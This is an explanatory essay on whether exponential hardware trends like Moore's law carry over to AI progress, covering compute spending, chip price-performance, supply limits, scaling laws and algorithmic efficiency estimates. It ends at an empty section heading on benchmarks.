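# Whether exponential hardware trends carry over to AI progress, and what limits the speed of AI adoption

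## Moore's law and the claim that AI follows a similar curve

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that carry out the chip's calculations. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, first described the pattern in 1965, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that it has held for more than fifty years. Many forecasters assume that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will improve, and spread through the economy, at a similar exponential pace or faster. But several steps lie between better chips and a changed economy, and each has its own growth rate.

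### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is how long one doubling takes. If it starts at N₀, then after time t it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor.

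Most things that grow exponentially eventually meet a limit, such as a full market or the smallest workable size of a material. Growth then slows, and the curve flattens into an S. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth at any moment is proportional to N × (1 − N/K), where N is the current size and K is the ceiling. Exponential growth is proportional to N alone. While N is a small fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the two curves nearly coincide.

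Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every year, one without limit and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

In year 4 the gap is about 1.5%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. The early data also give almost no information about the height of the ceiling, since raising it to 10,000 changes the year-4 value only from 15.8 to 16.0. The higher ceiling doesn't delay the slowdown by much either. The curve reaches half its ceiling after about ten years with the lower ceiling and a little over thirteen with the higher one, because a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings.

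### What Moore claimed

The original forecast was about manufacturing cost. Adding components to a single piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging, so each component gets cheaper, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that this cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. His evidence was thin, since he had drawn his line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

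The trend held anyway, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined what had produced it. Sixteen annual doublings since 1959 had increased the number of components per chip 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly eliminating wasted space. Measured in doublings, larger chips contributed roughly 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6.

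Gains from cleverer design were running out. The densest memory chips had little space left to save, and Moore expected at most another factor of four. Without those gains, larger chips and finer lines would supply a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. He rounded this to a doubling every two years and expected the change by the end of the decade, though it came sooner. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that he had counted on a new type of memory chip to sustain the old pace for a few more years, but stray radiation corrupted its contents and the pace slowed immediately. Nobody could have told from the smooth overall curve that it was the product of three separate trends, one of them close to its limit.

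People also credit Moore with a third figure, a doubling every 18 months. The Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law* attributes it to David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about overall chip performance.

Both of Moore's own versions of the law count components. They do not measure how fast a computer runs, let alone how much people gain from using it. Our World in Data notes that the transistor count "in itself doesn't matter" to users, but it affects speed and cost, which do.

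Moore's law is "really about economics", as Moore wrote in his retrospective, rather than a law of nature. A chip maker that fell behind the leading edge had higher costs and slower products, so every firm aimed for the pace it expected of its rivals. The industry eventually wrote that pace into a shared roadmap, with a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Firms then moved to two-year generations to get ahead of one another. Some of the law's regularity therefore came from companies working to a known schedule.

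### How the claim widened

Moore (1995) remarked in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law* that people were using the term "Moore's law" for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A decade later he wrote that people applied it to "nearly any exponential change in technology". He also gave an example of how extrapolating such trends can fail. In 1975 he had observed that silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were growing about as fast as the chips and could be expected to continue. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. When Moore recounted this, the industry was using 300-millimetre (about 12-inch) wafers.

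The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil turned the loose usage into a general theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He measured calculations per second per $1,000 instead of transistor counts, and plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century. By his figures, the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and one year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

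Kurzweil accepted that each computing technology follows an S-curve, including the integrated circuits behind Moore's law, which he expected to end no later than 2019. He argued that when one technology nears its limit, another takes over, and that this "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential". He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and held that it "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process".

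He proposed a feedback mechanism in which better computers help people design better computers. His simplest model has two quantities, computing power per dollar (V) and knowledge of how to build computers (W). V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate rises over time.

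The result depends heavily on the first of those proportions. If each improvement needs more new knowledge than the last, so that V rises only with the square root of W, the feedback remains, but computing power per dollar grows only linearly. Kurzweil thought his own assumption was, if anything, too cautious, because separate inventions tend to multiply one another's effects.

Kurzweil illustrated exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field. The full board comes to 18 million trillion. By Kurzweil's count, computing had just passed the halfway square. He expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the raw computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations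 per second. He called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and he expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, extended Moore's law from computers to the prices of other goods and services. He began from the premise that "technological progress follows an exponential curve" when viewed over a long enough period. He described Moore's law as chips becoming "twice as powerful for the same price" about every two years, which is a claim about price and performance rather than transistors. He then asked readers to imagine decades in which housing, education, food and clothing all "became half as expensive every two years". At that rate, a $300,000 house would cost about $290 after twenty years.

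Altman argued that because labour is the main cost at many stages of production, AI that does the work cheaply lowers the price of what it produces. If robots build the houses, and other robots build those robots, the savings compound. He presented this as something technology can deliver, but did not say when prices would begin to halve.

In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, or by half every 3.6 months. He compared this with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, and called the AI trend "unbelievably stronger". He also wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to build and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and that the social and economic value of these equal gains grows faster than exponentially.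 In this account, exponential growth in spending produces linear growth in intelligence and more-than-exponential growth in value. Only spending and value follow a path like Moore's curve, and value depends on what people manage to do with the systems. Altman did not expect a sudden break: "The world will not change all at once; it never does."

These claims are all compared to Moore's law, but they concern different things and imply very different futures. The last column of the table below extrapolates each rate over ten years.

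| Source of the claim | Quantity | Pace | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the cheapest chip | Doubles every year | 1,024-fold rise |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | Doubles every two years | 32-fold rise |
| House, in the Alignment Forum entry | Chip performance | Doubles every 18 months | About 100-fold rise |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubles every year, and speeding up | More than 1,024-fold rise |
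| Altman, *Moore's Law for Everything* | Price of goods in general | Halves every two years | Fall to 1/32 |
| Altman, *Three Observations* | Price of a given level of AI | Falls tenfold every year | Fall to one ten-billionth |

### From better chips to wide use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supplied a vocabulary for the later steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They separate four things that talk of "AI progress" tends to run together:

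- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, a team or a firm to use a technology.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which the level of adoption rises. For a sufficiently disruptive technology it may require changes to the structure of firms, to social norms and to laws.

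In legal contract review, the language model is the invention, and a program that uses it to flag risky clauses is the innovation. Adoption happens when a law firm starts to use the program. Diffusion is the spread of such programs through the profession, along with any resulting changes to fees, training and liability. Availability is separate from adoption and diffusion. A company can release a product worldwide in a day, but people still need time to change their habits and learn where the product goes wrong.

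Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect large economic effects to take decades. They also describe innovation and diffusion as a loop, in which developers learn from how people use the product and improve it. The stages therefore overlap, and delays in use can also slow development.

Including hardware, the chain from better chips to economic effects has six links, and a growth rate can fail to carry over at any of them. Better chips give more computing power per dollar. Developers turn computing power, which also depends on how many chips they buy, into capability, meaning what a system can do in a test. The system then has to do the work reliably under the conditions of an actual job. Organisations have to change their procedures, skills and rules to use it. Use becomes wide and deep enough to show in the economy as a whole only after those changes.

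Growth can slow from one link in the chain to the next in several ways. If chips double in performance per dollar every two years, they improve by 41% a year. If the next quantity in the chain grows only with the square root of that performance, it doubles every four years, or grows 19% a year. A second square-root link stretches the doubling time to eight years and cuts the growth rate to 9%. A logarithmic link slows growth more, turning exponential growth into a fixed gain each year, and a link with a ceiling produces an S-curve. Developers can also add growth partway along the chain, for example by spending more on chips each year or finding methods that need less computing power.

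## How much of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips

Most of the yearly growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models comes from bigger budgets. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 2026). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Chip price-performance, the computing operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, has risen only 1.49-fold a year.

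### Dividing the growth between chips and money

The number of operations in a training run equals the dollars spent times the operations per dollar, so the two growth factors multiply. Their product, 5.2, is close to the fivefold growth in compute, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor can be assigned a share of the growth.

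| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 1.25 | 76% |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49× | 0.40 | 24% |
| Both together | 5.2× | 1.65 | 100% |

Of every four doublings in training compute, then, roughly one came from better chips and three from spending more.

The split is approximate because the series cover different periods. The compute figure starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure in 2023, while Epoch AI states no period for the cost figure. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and $40 million to train in 2023, and that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in 2025. Compute rose 24-fold and cost 12.5-fold, so each dollar bought 1.9 times as much computation. By this comparison, higher spending accounts for 80% of the growth and cheaper computation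 for 20%.

Spending's share is smaller in older data. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI put the growth of training compute since 2018 at 4.2-fold a year. These figures imply that spending accounts for about 61% of the growth. Its share is more than half in every version of the calculation, and in *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. The estimate that better chips account for exactly a quarter is less certain.

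Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 by physical cause. Each year, the chips in frontier training runs became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%. These shares measure something slightly different from the first split, because a faster chip usually costs more too. Using more chips and running them for longer both cost money, so they count as spending.

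Longer runs can't contribute much more. Chips and training methods improve while a run is under way, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a developer who started too early. Suppose these improvements compound at a continuous rate g, and the model must be ready by a fixed date. A run of length L gains in proportion to its length but starts with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL), so its result is proportional to

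L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of training methods and chip price-performance. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year and the best length is about 8.6 months. On the recent trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers would have to train on more chips at once to make up the difference.

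### How long a tenfold increase takes

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.4 years. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year, and the same rise would take ln 10 / ln 1.49 = 5.8 years.

The second figure depends on a short and uneven record. Epoch AI calculated price-performance for each of the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025, dividing the combined peak performance of the chips purchased by their combined price in constant dollars. The 90% interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%, so a tenfold improvement would take between 4.5 and 7.5 years. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year, and most of the gain over the whole period came from buyers moving to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

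Price-performance has improved more slowly over the longer term than it has since 2023. It has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes 8.3 years. Grace (2017) compared older hardware prices and found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that on recent measures it was taking more like twelve. She warned that the price data were a mess, but her comparison is still a reason not to treat the pace since 2023 as constant.

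| What grows | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Chip price-performance since 2023 | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Chip price-performance since the early 2010s | 1.32× | 8.3 years |

### What happened to Moore's law

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper. Both of those benefits have ended, and chip designers have had to find gains elsewhere.

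The speed benefit came from Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to the product of its capacitance, the square of its voltage, and its switching frequency. When manufacturers shrank every dimension by a factor of k, capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and frequency could rise by it. Power per transistor therefore fell by a factor of k², and so did the transistor's area. A chip could hold k² times as many transistors, each running k times faster, without getting hotter.

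In the mid-2000s voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size, because transistors at very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. With voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of k while raising the frequency to match makes every square millimetre produce k² times as much heat, so designers stopped raising the frequency. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, an Asterisk magazine article published after GPT-4's release. Designers now use extra transistors mostly to do more operations in parallel, which suits AI training because it consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

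Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling a few years later, in 2011, with the generation of chips the industry calls 28-nanometre, and has risen since. Moore's law therefore stalled more than a decade ago by the cost standard of his 1965 forecast, but the number of transistors on the most advanced chips kept growing.

Growth in transistor density is slowing too. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel, of the investment firm Warburg Pincus, reported that industry sources expected the next doubling of transistor density to take ten years instead of two. The parts of a transistor that control current are approaching atomic dimensions, and patterning them takes special light sources and repeated exposures. A new leading-edge factory costs more than $10 billion. Kressel didn't expect computing to stagnate, and pointed to three-dimensional chip structures and to packaging that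 puts memory and logic closer together.

Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Part of the gain comes from more transistors, and part from designing the chips specifically for the arithmetic that AI models use.

Narrower number formats have also made chips faster. A 32-bit format records a number more precisely than an 8-bit one, but AI models can work with the less precise version, and halving the width roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so it yields about an eightfold speed-up. Developers already use 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. The 49% growth in price-performance excludes this gain because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the width of its numbers, so doubling the speed by halving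 the width leaves the result unchanged.

Prices also include the seller's profit. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times the peak performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap probably exists because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Stronger competition could lower Nvidia's margin and make computing cheaper without any technical progress, though this would be a one-time gain.

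### The research behind each doubling

Chip makers have kept density growing by employing more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, meaning the percentage improvement each one produces. It found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, put the fall in productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry needs twice as many researchers every ten years to keep density doubling on schedule, or about 15% more for each two-year doubling than for the last.

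Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the draft, disputes the word "harder". Some 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added far more transistors per chip than the first. On this view, the latest doubling naturally took more people, and there was never a reason to expect a fixed staff to deliver exponential growth.

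The objection is fair as a point about language, but it makes extrapolation look weaker. Both sides accept that steady doubling has required a growing research effort. If that effort stopped growing and research productivity kept falling with each doubling as it has in the past, a doubling time of two years would stretch to about 3.4 years after one decade and 4.7 years after two decades.

The estimate that computing power would take 5.8 years to rise tenfold without more spending assumes that chips would keep improving at their recent pace. But sales of AI chips help pay for research into the next generation. If spending levelled off, research budgets might too, and price-performance would probably improve more slowly.

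### Outgrowing the supply of chips

Spending more can increase a developer's share of the world's chips faster than it can increase the number of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of the supply will double every year.

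If that share starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches 8% after three years and 64% after six. In the seventh year, a single training run would need more than the entire supply. Starting from 0.1% postpones that point by only 3.3 years. In practice the limit comes earlier, because companies also need chips to run finished models for their customers. The installed stock of chips has recently grown faster than sales, tripling in 2025. If the stock kept tripling every year, the share of it needed for a single run would double about every 16 months instead of every 12, so training would still reach the limit, but later.

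The same arithmetic applies to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled each year. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

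After that, a leading developer's computing power can grow only about as fast as the total supply. The computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, which implies that spending on them grows 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7-fold. This matches the roughly 70% annual growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Better chips account for about 44% of this slower growth in computing power, compared with 24% of the growth for the largest training runs. Hardware improvements therefore matter more as developers run out of chips to take from other uses.

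To keep computing power growing fourfold a year from then on, the industry would have to increase its capital spending about 2.7-fold every year. Epoch AI suggests $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, as a possible starting point for 2027. After three years of such growth, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion, close to a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

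### Memory, power and construction

Factories can't raise output as quickly as buyers can raise their budgets. In 2025 the tightest constraints on AI chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Three companies make most of it. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading processors and also assembles the final package.

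Supply responds to demand. Shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom rose about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Growth across the industry may still be slowing, though Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI also made that estimate before Nvidia had reported any sales of its new Rubin generation.

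The limit that memory places on training compute has changed. Asterisk earlier calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory speeds kept to their slow historical trend and developers let the time spent moving data no more than double. The article also described workarounds, including high-bandwidth memory, which then cost about 40 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Developers bought the expensive memory, and just over two years after GPT-4, Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute. The constraint has shifted from memory speed to the amount of high-bandwidth memory that three companies can make.

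Fattorini and colleagues estimate that electricity makes up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so getting enough power to one place is a bigger difficulty than paying for it. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, but work per dollar has improved at about the same rate. The power needed for each dollar of chips has therefore stayed roughly flat, and demand for electricity rises with spending. By late 2025, AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of capacity, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

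A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases almost 30-fold in that time, so developers must commit to a site long before they know what they will need. Based on construction plans, single sites seem likely to grow more slowly. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about 2.5 times as much fourteen months later. Fivefold annual growth would require 6.5 times as much over that period. Developers can close some of the gap by spreading a training run across several sites.

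### Whether spending can keep growing through 2030

Epoch AI's trends page describes the growth in compute, cost and power as "set to continue through 2030". There is good reason to expect more growth for at least part of that time, because much of the world's AI computing power still lies outside the leading developers, who can buy or rent more of it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

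The companies that build the data centres are also spending more. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet were on course for about $725 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in April that Alphabet's finance chief expected a significant further increase in 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. That cost is just over a quarter of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

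Capital spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction, so further large increases depend on outside finance or faster growth in AI revenue. Epoch AI itself cautions that rapid growth in capital spending is not guaranteed after 2026.

The claim that the largest run's compute will grow fivefold a year is also much stronger than the claim that it will grow. From 2026 to 2030, that rate would multiply the run's compute by 625, while supply growing 2.5-fold a year would increase 39-fold. The run's share of supply would have to rise 16-fold, which is impossible if it starts above about 6%. The starting share can't be determined from public data. At the end of 2025, xAI's computing stock was about 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's operational total, and OpenAI's was about 11%. If the largest run now takes 2% of supply, the largest run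 in 2030 would need about a third.

Fivefold annual growth could therefore last a few more years, but sustaining it until 2030 would require either an extraordinary concentration of chips or a sharp acceleration in chip production. Recent data can't show whether the slowdown has begun, because developers of closed models have disclosed little about their training compute since early 2025. If growth in the largest runs slows to the growth rate of chip supply, a tenfold increase will take about 2.5 years instead of 1.4. Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed level, because companies would keep adding new and better chips to the ones they already have.

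## How computing power becomes capability, and what kind of curve results

Exponential growth in training compute has made AI systems steadily more capable, but the same progress can look like a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on how capability is measured. The returns to computing power are small when measured by prediction error, the metric closest to the training process.

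### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's training compute, size or data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found that

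L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula applies when developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more data.

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that amount takes 8.6 years, and each year's growth lowers the loss by 7.7%. The loss falls exponentially over time, but at a twentieth of compute's exponential growth rate.

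Halving the loss from 3 to 1.5 more than quadruples the probability the model typically assigns to the right token, from 5% (e⁻³) to 22%.

Later formulas usually add a floor. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the basic law is L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute (C) a developer uses, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Only the part above the floor shrinks as a power law. If the loss is 3.0 and the floor is 1.9, halving the excess only lowers the loss to 2.45. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their own data but noted that the loss had to level off before reaching zero.

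The exponents in scaling laws come from experiments, and theory has only begun to explain them. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues present what they describe as the first theory that predicts the exponents for modern language models. The theory uses two statistical properties of the text and covers only models limited by the amount of data. Its predictions matched training runs on two text collections. In other cases, forecasts from scaling laws still rely on extending a fitted line beyond the measured results.

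Kaplan and colleagues also concluded, wrongly, that developers should put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues' study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2-fold. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced one of Kaplan's fits by copying the original training schedule and leaving the model's last layer out of the parameter count. Chinchilla's correction made training more efficient, but the returns to compute still followed a power law.

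### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers now spend compute in two further ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This has produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can also let a trained model work longer on each question, which increases inference compute (the computation used to run the model after training).

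In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI to compare the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model from about 20% to 80%. Ord found similar slopes for other models and tests. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute.

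Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the original text-prediction stage. Once the two stages cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. When Ord wrote in November 2025, xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached that point, and he thought other developers were close. He estimated that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which he considered infeasible.

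He concluded that most further gains from this method would have to come from inference. A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If an answer needs 30 times as many tokens, it costs about 30 times as much, and having more customers doesn't lower the cost per answer.

Ord inferred these ratios mainly from one company's charts, some of which had no absolute numbers on their axes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also describes the data as thin, and argues in response that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Altman claimed, a thirtyfold increase in cost is offset in about 18 months. The newest capabilities could therefore always be expensive, even though the price of each one soon falls.

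### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Researchers multiply this efficiency gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in what they call effective compute. If efficiency triples each year while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The million-fold increase that halves the loss then takes 5.1 years instead of 8.6, or 3.5 years if efficiency improves tenfold a year.

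Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. The usual reference point, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimates a threefold yearly improvement in the text-prediction stage of training between 2012 and 2023. Two later estimates appear in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives a best guess for all stages of training. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

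| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Text-prediction stage, 2012–2023 | 3× | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All stages of training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | |

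Some of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI's analysis tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, so it measures how quickly developers can repeat an achievement. Repeating an achievement is easier than making it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's output (distillation). In one early case that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. MIRI's two figures come from the same data, so the difference between them shows how much the averaging matters. The analysis gives 20-fold as the expected figure for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

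The calculations are also extremely sensitive. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is the gain from more compute, and b captures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of Meta's Llama models that shared the same methods and differed only in compute and size. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and the average slope was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is the denominator of the exponent, a modest error in it changes the result greatly. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of 20.

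### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates treat efficiency as a multiplier that applies equally to small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern model with older equivalents, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with a change of architecture included, the combined reduction in these small models was a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate reductions.

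Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older language model architecture that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer, which processes many tokens in parallel. The transformer saves more as models use more compute. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to 2023 compute levels and added the Chinchilla correction and several smaller changes, which gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88% of that gain.

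This evidence suggests that much of the efficiency gain that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from just two, whose benefit grew as developers used more compute. If compute stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop too. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point, because progress that looks exponential compared with an LSTM can be close to zero compared with a transformer.

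The conclusions extrapolate a long way, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations to models trained with 10²³. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the progress. It points out that capability kept improving in the year before February 2026 even though training compute didn't grow much, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

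### Benchmarks and the Capabilities Index

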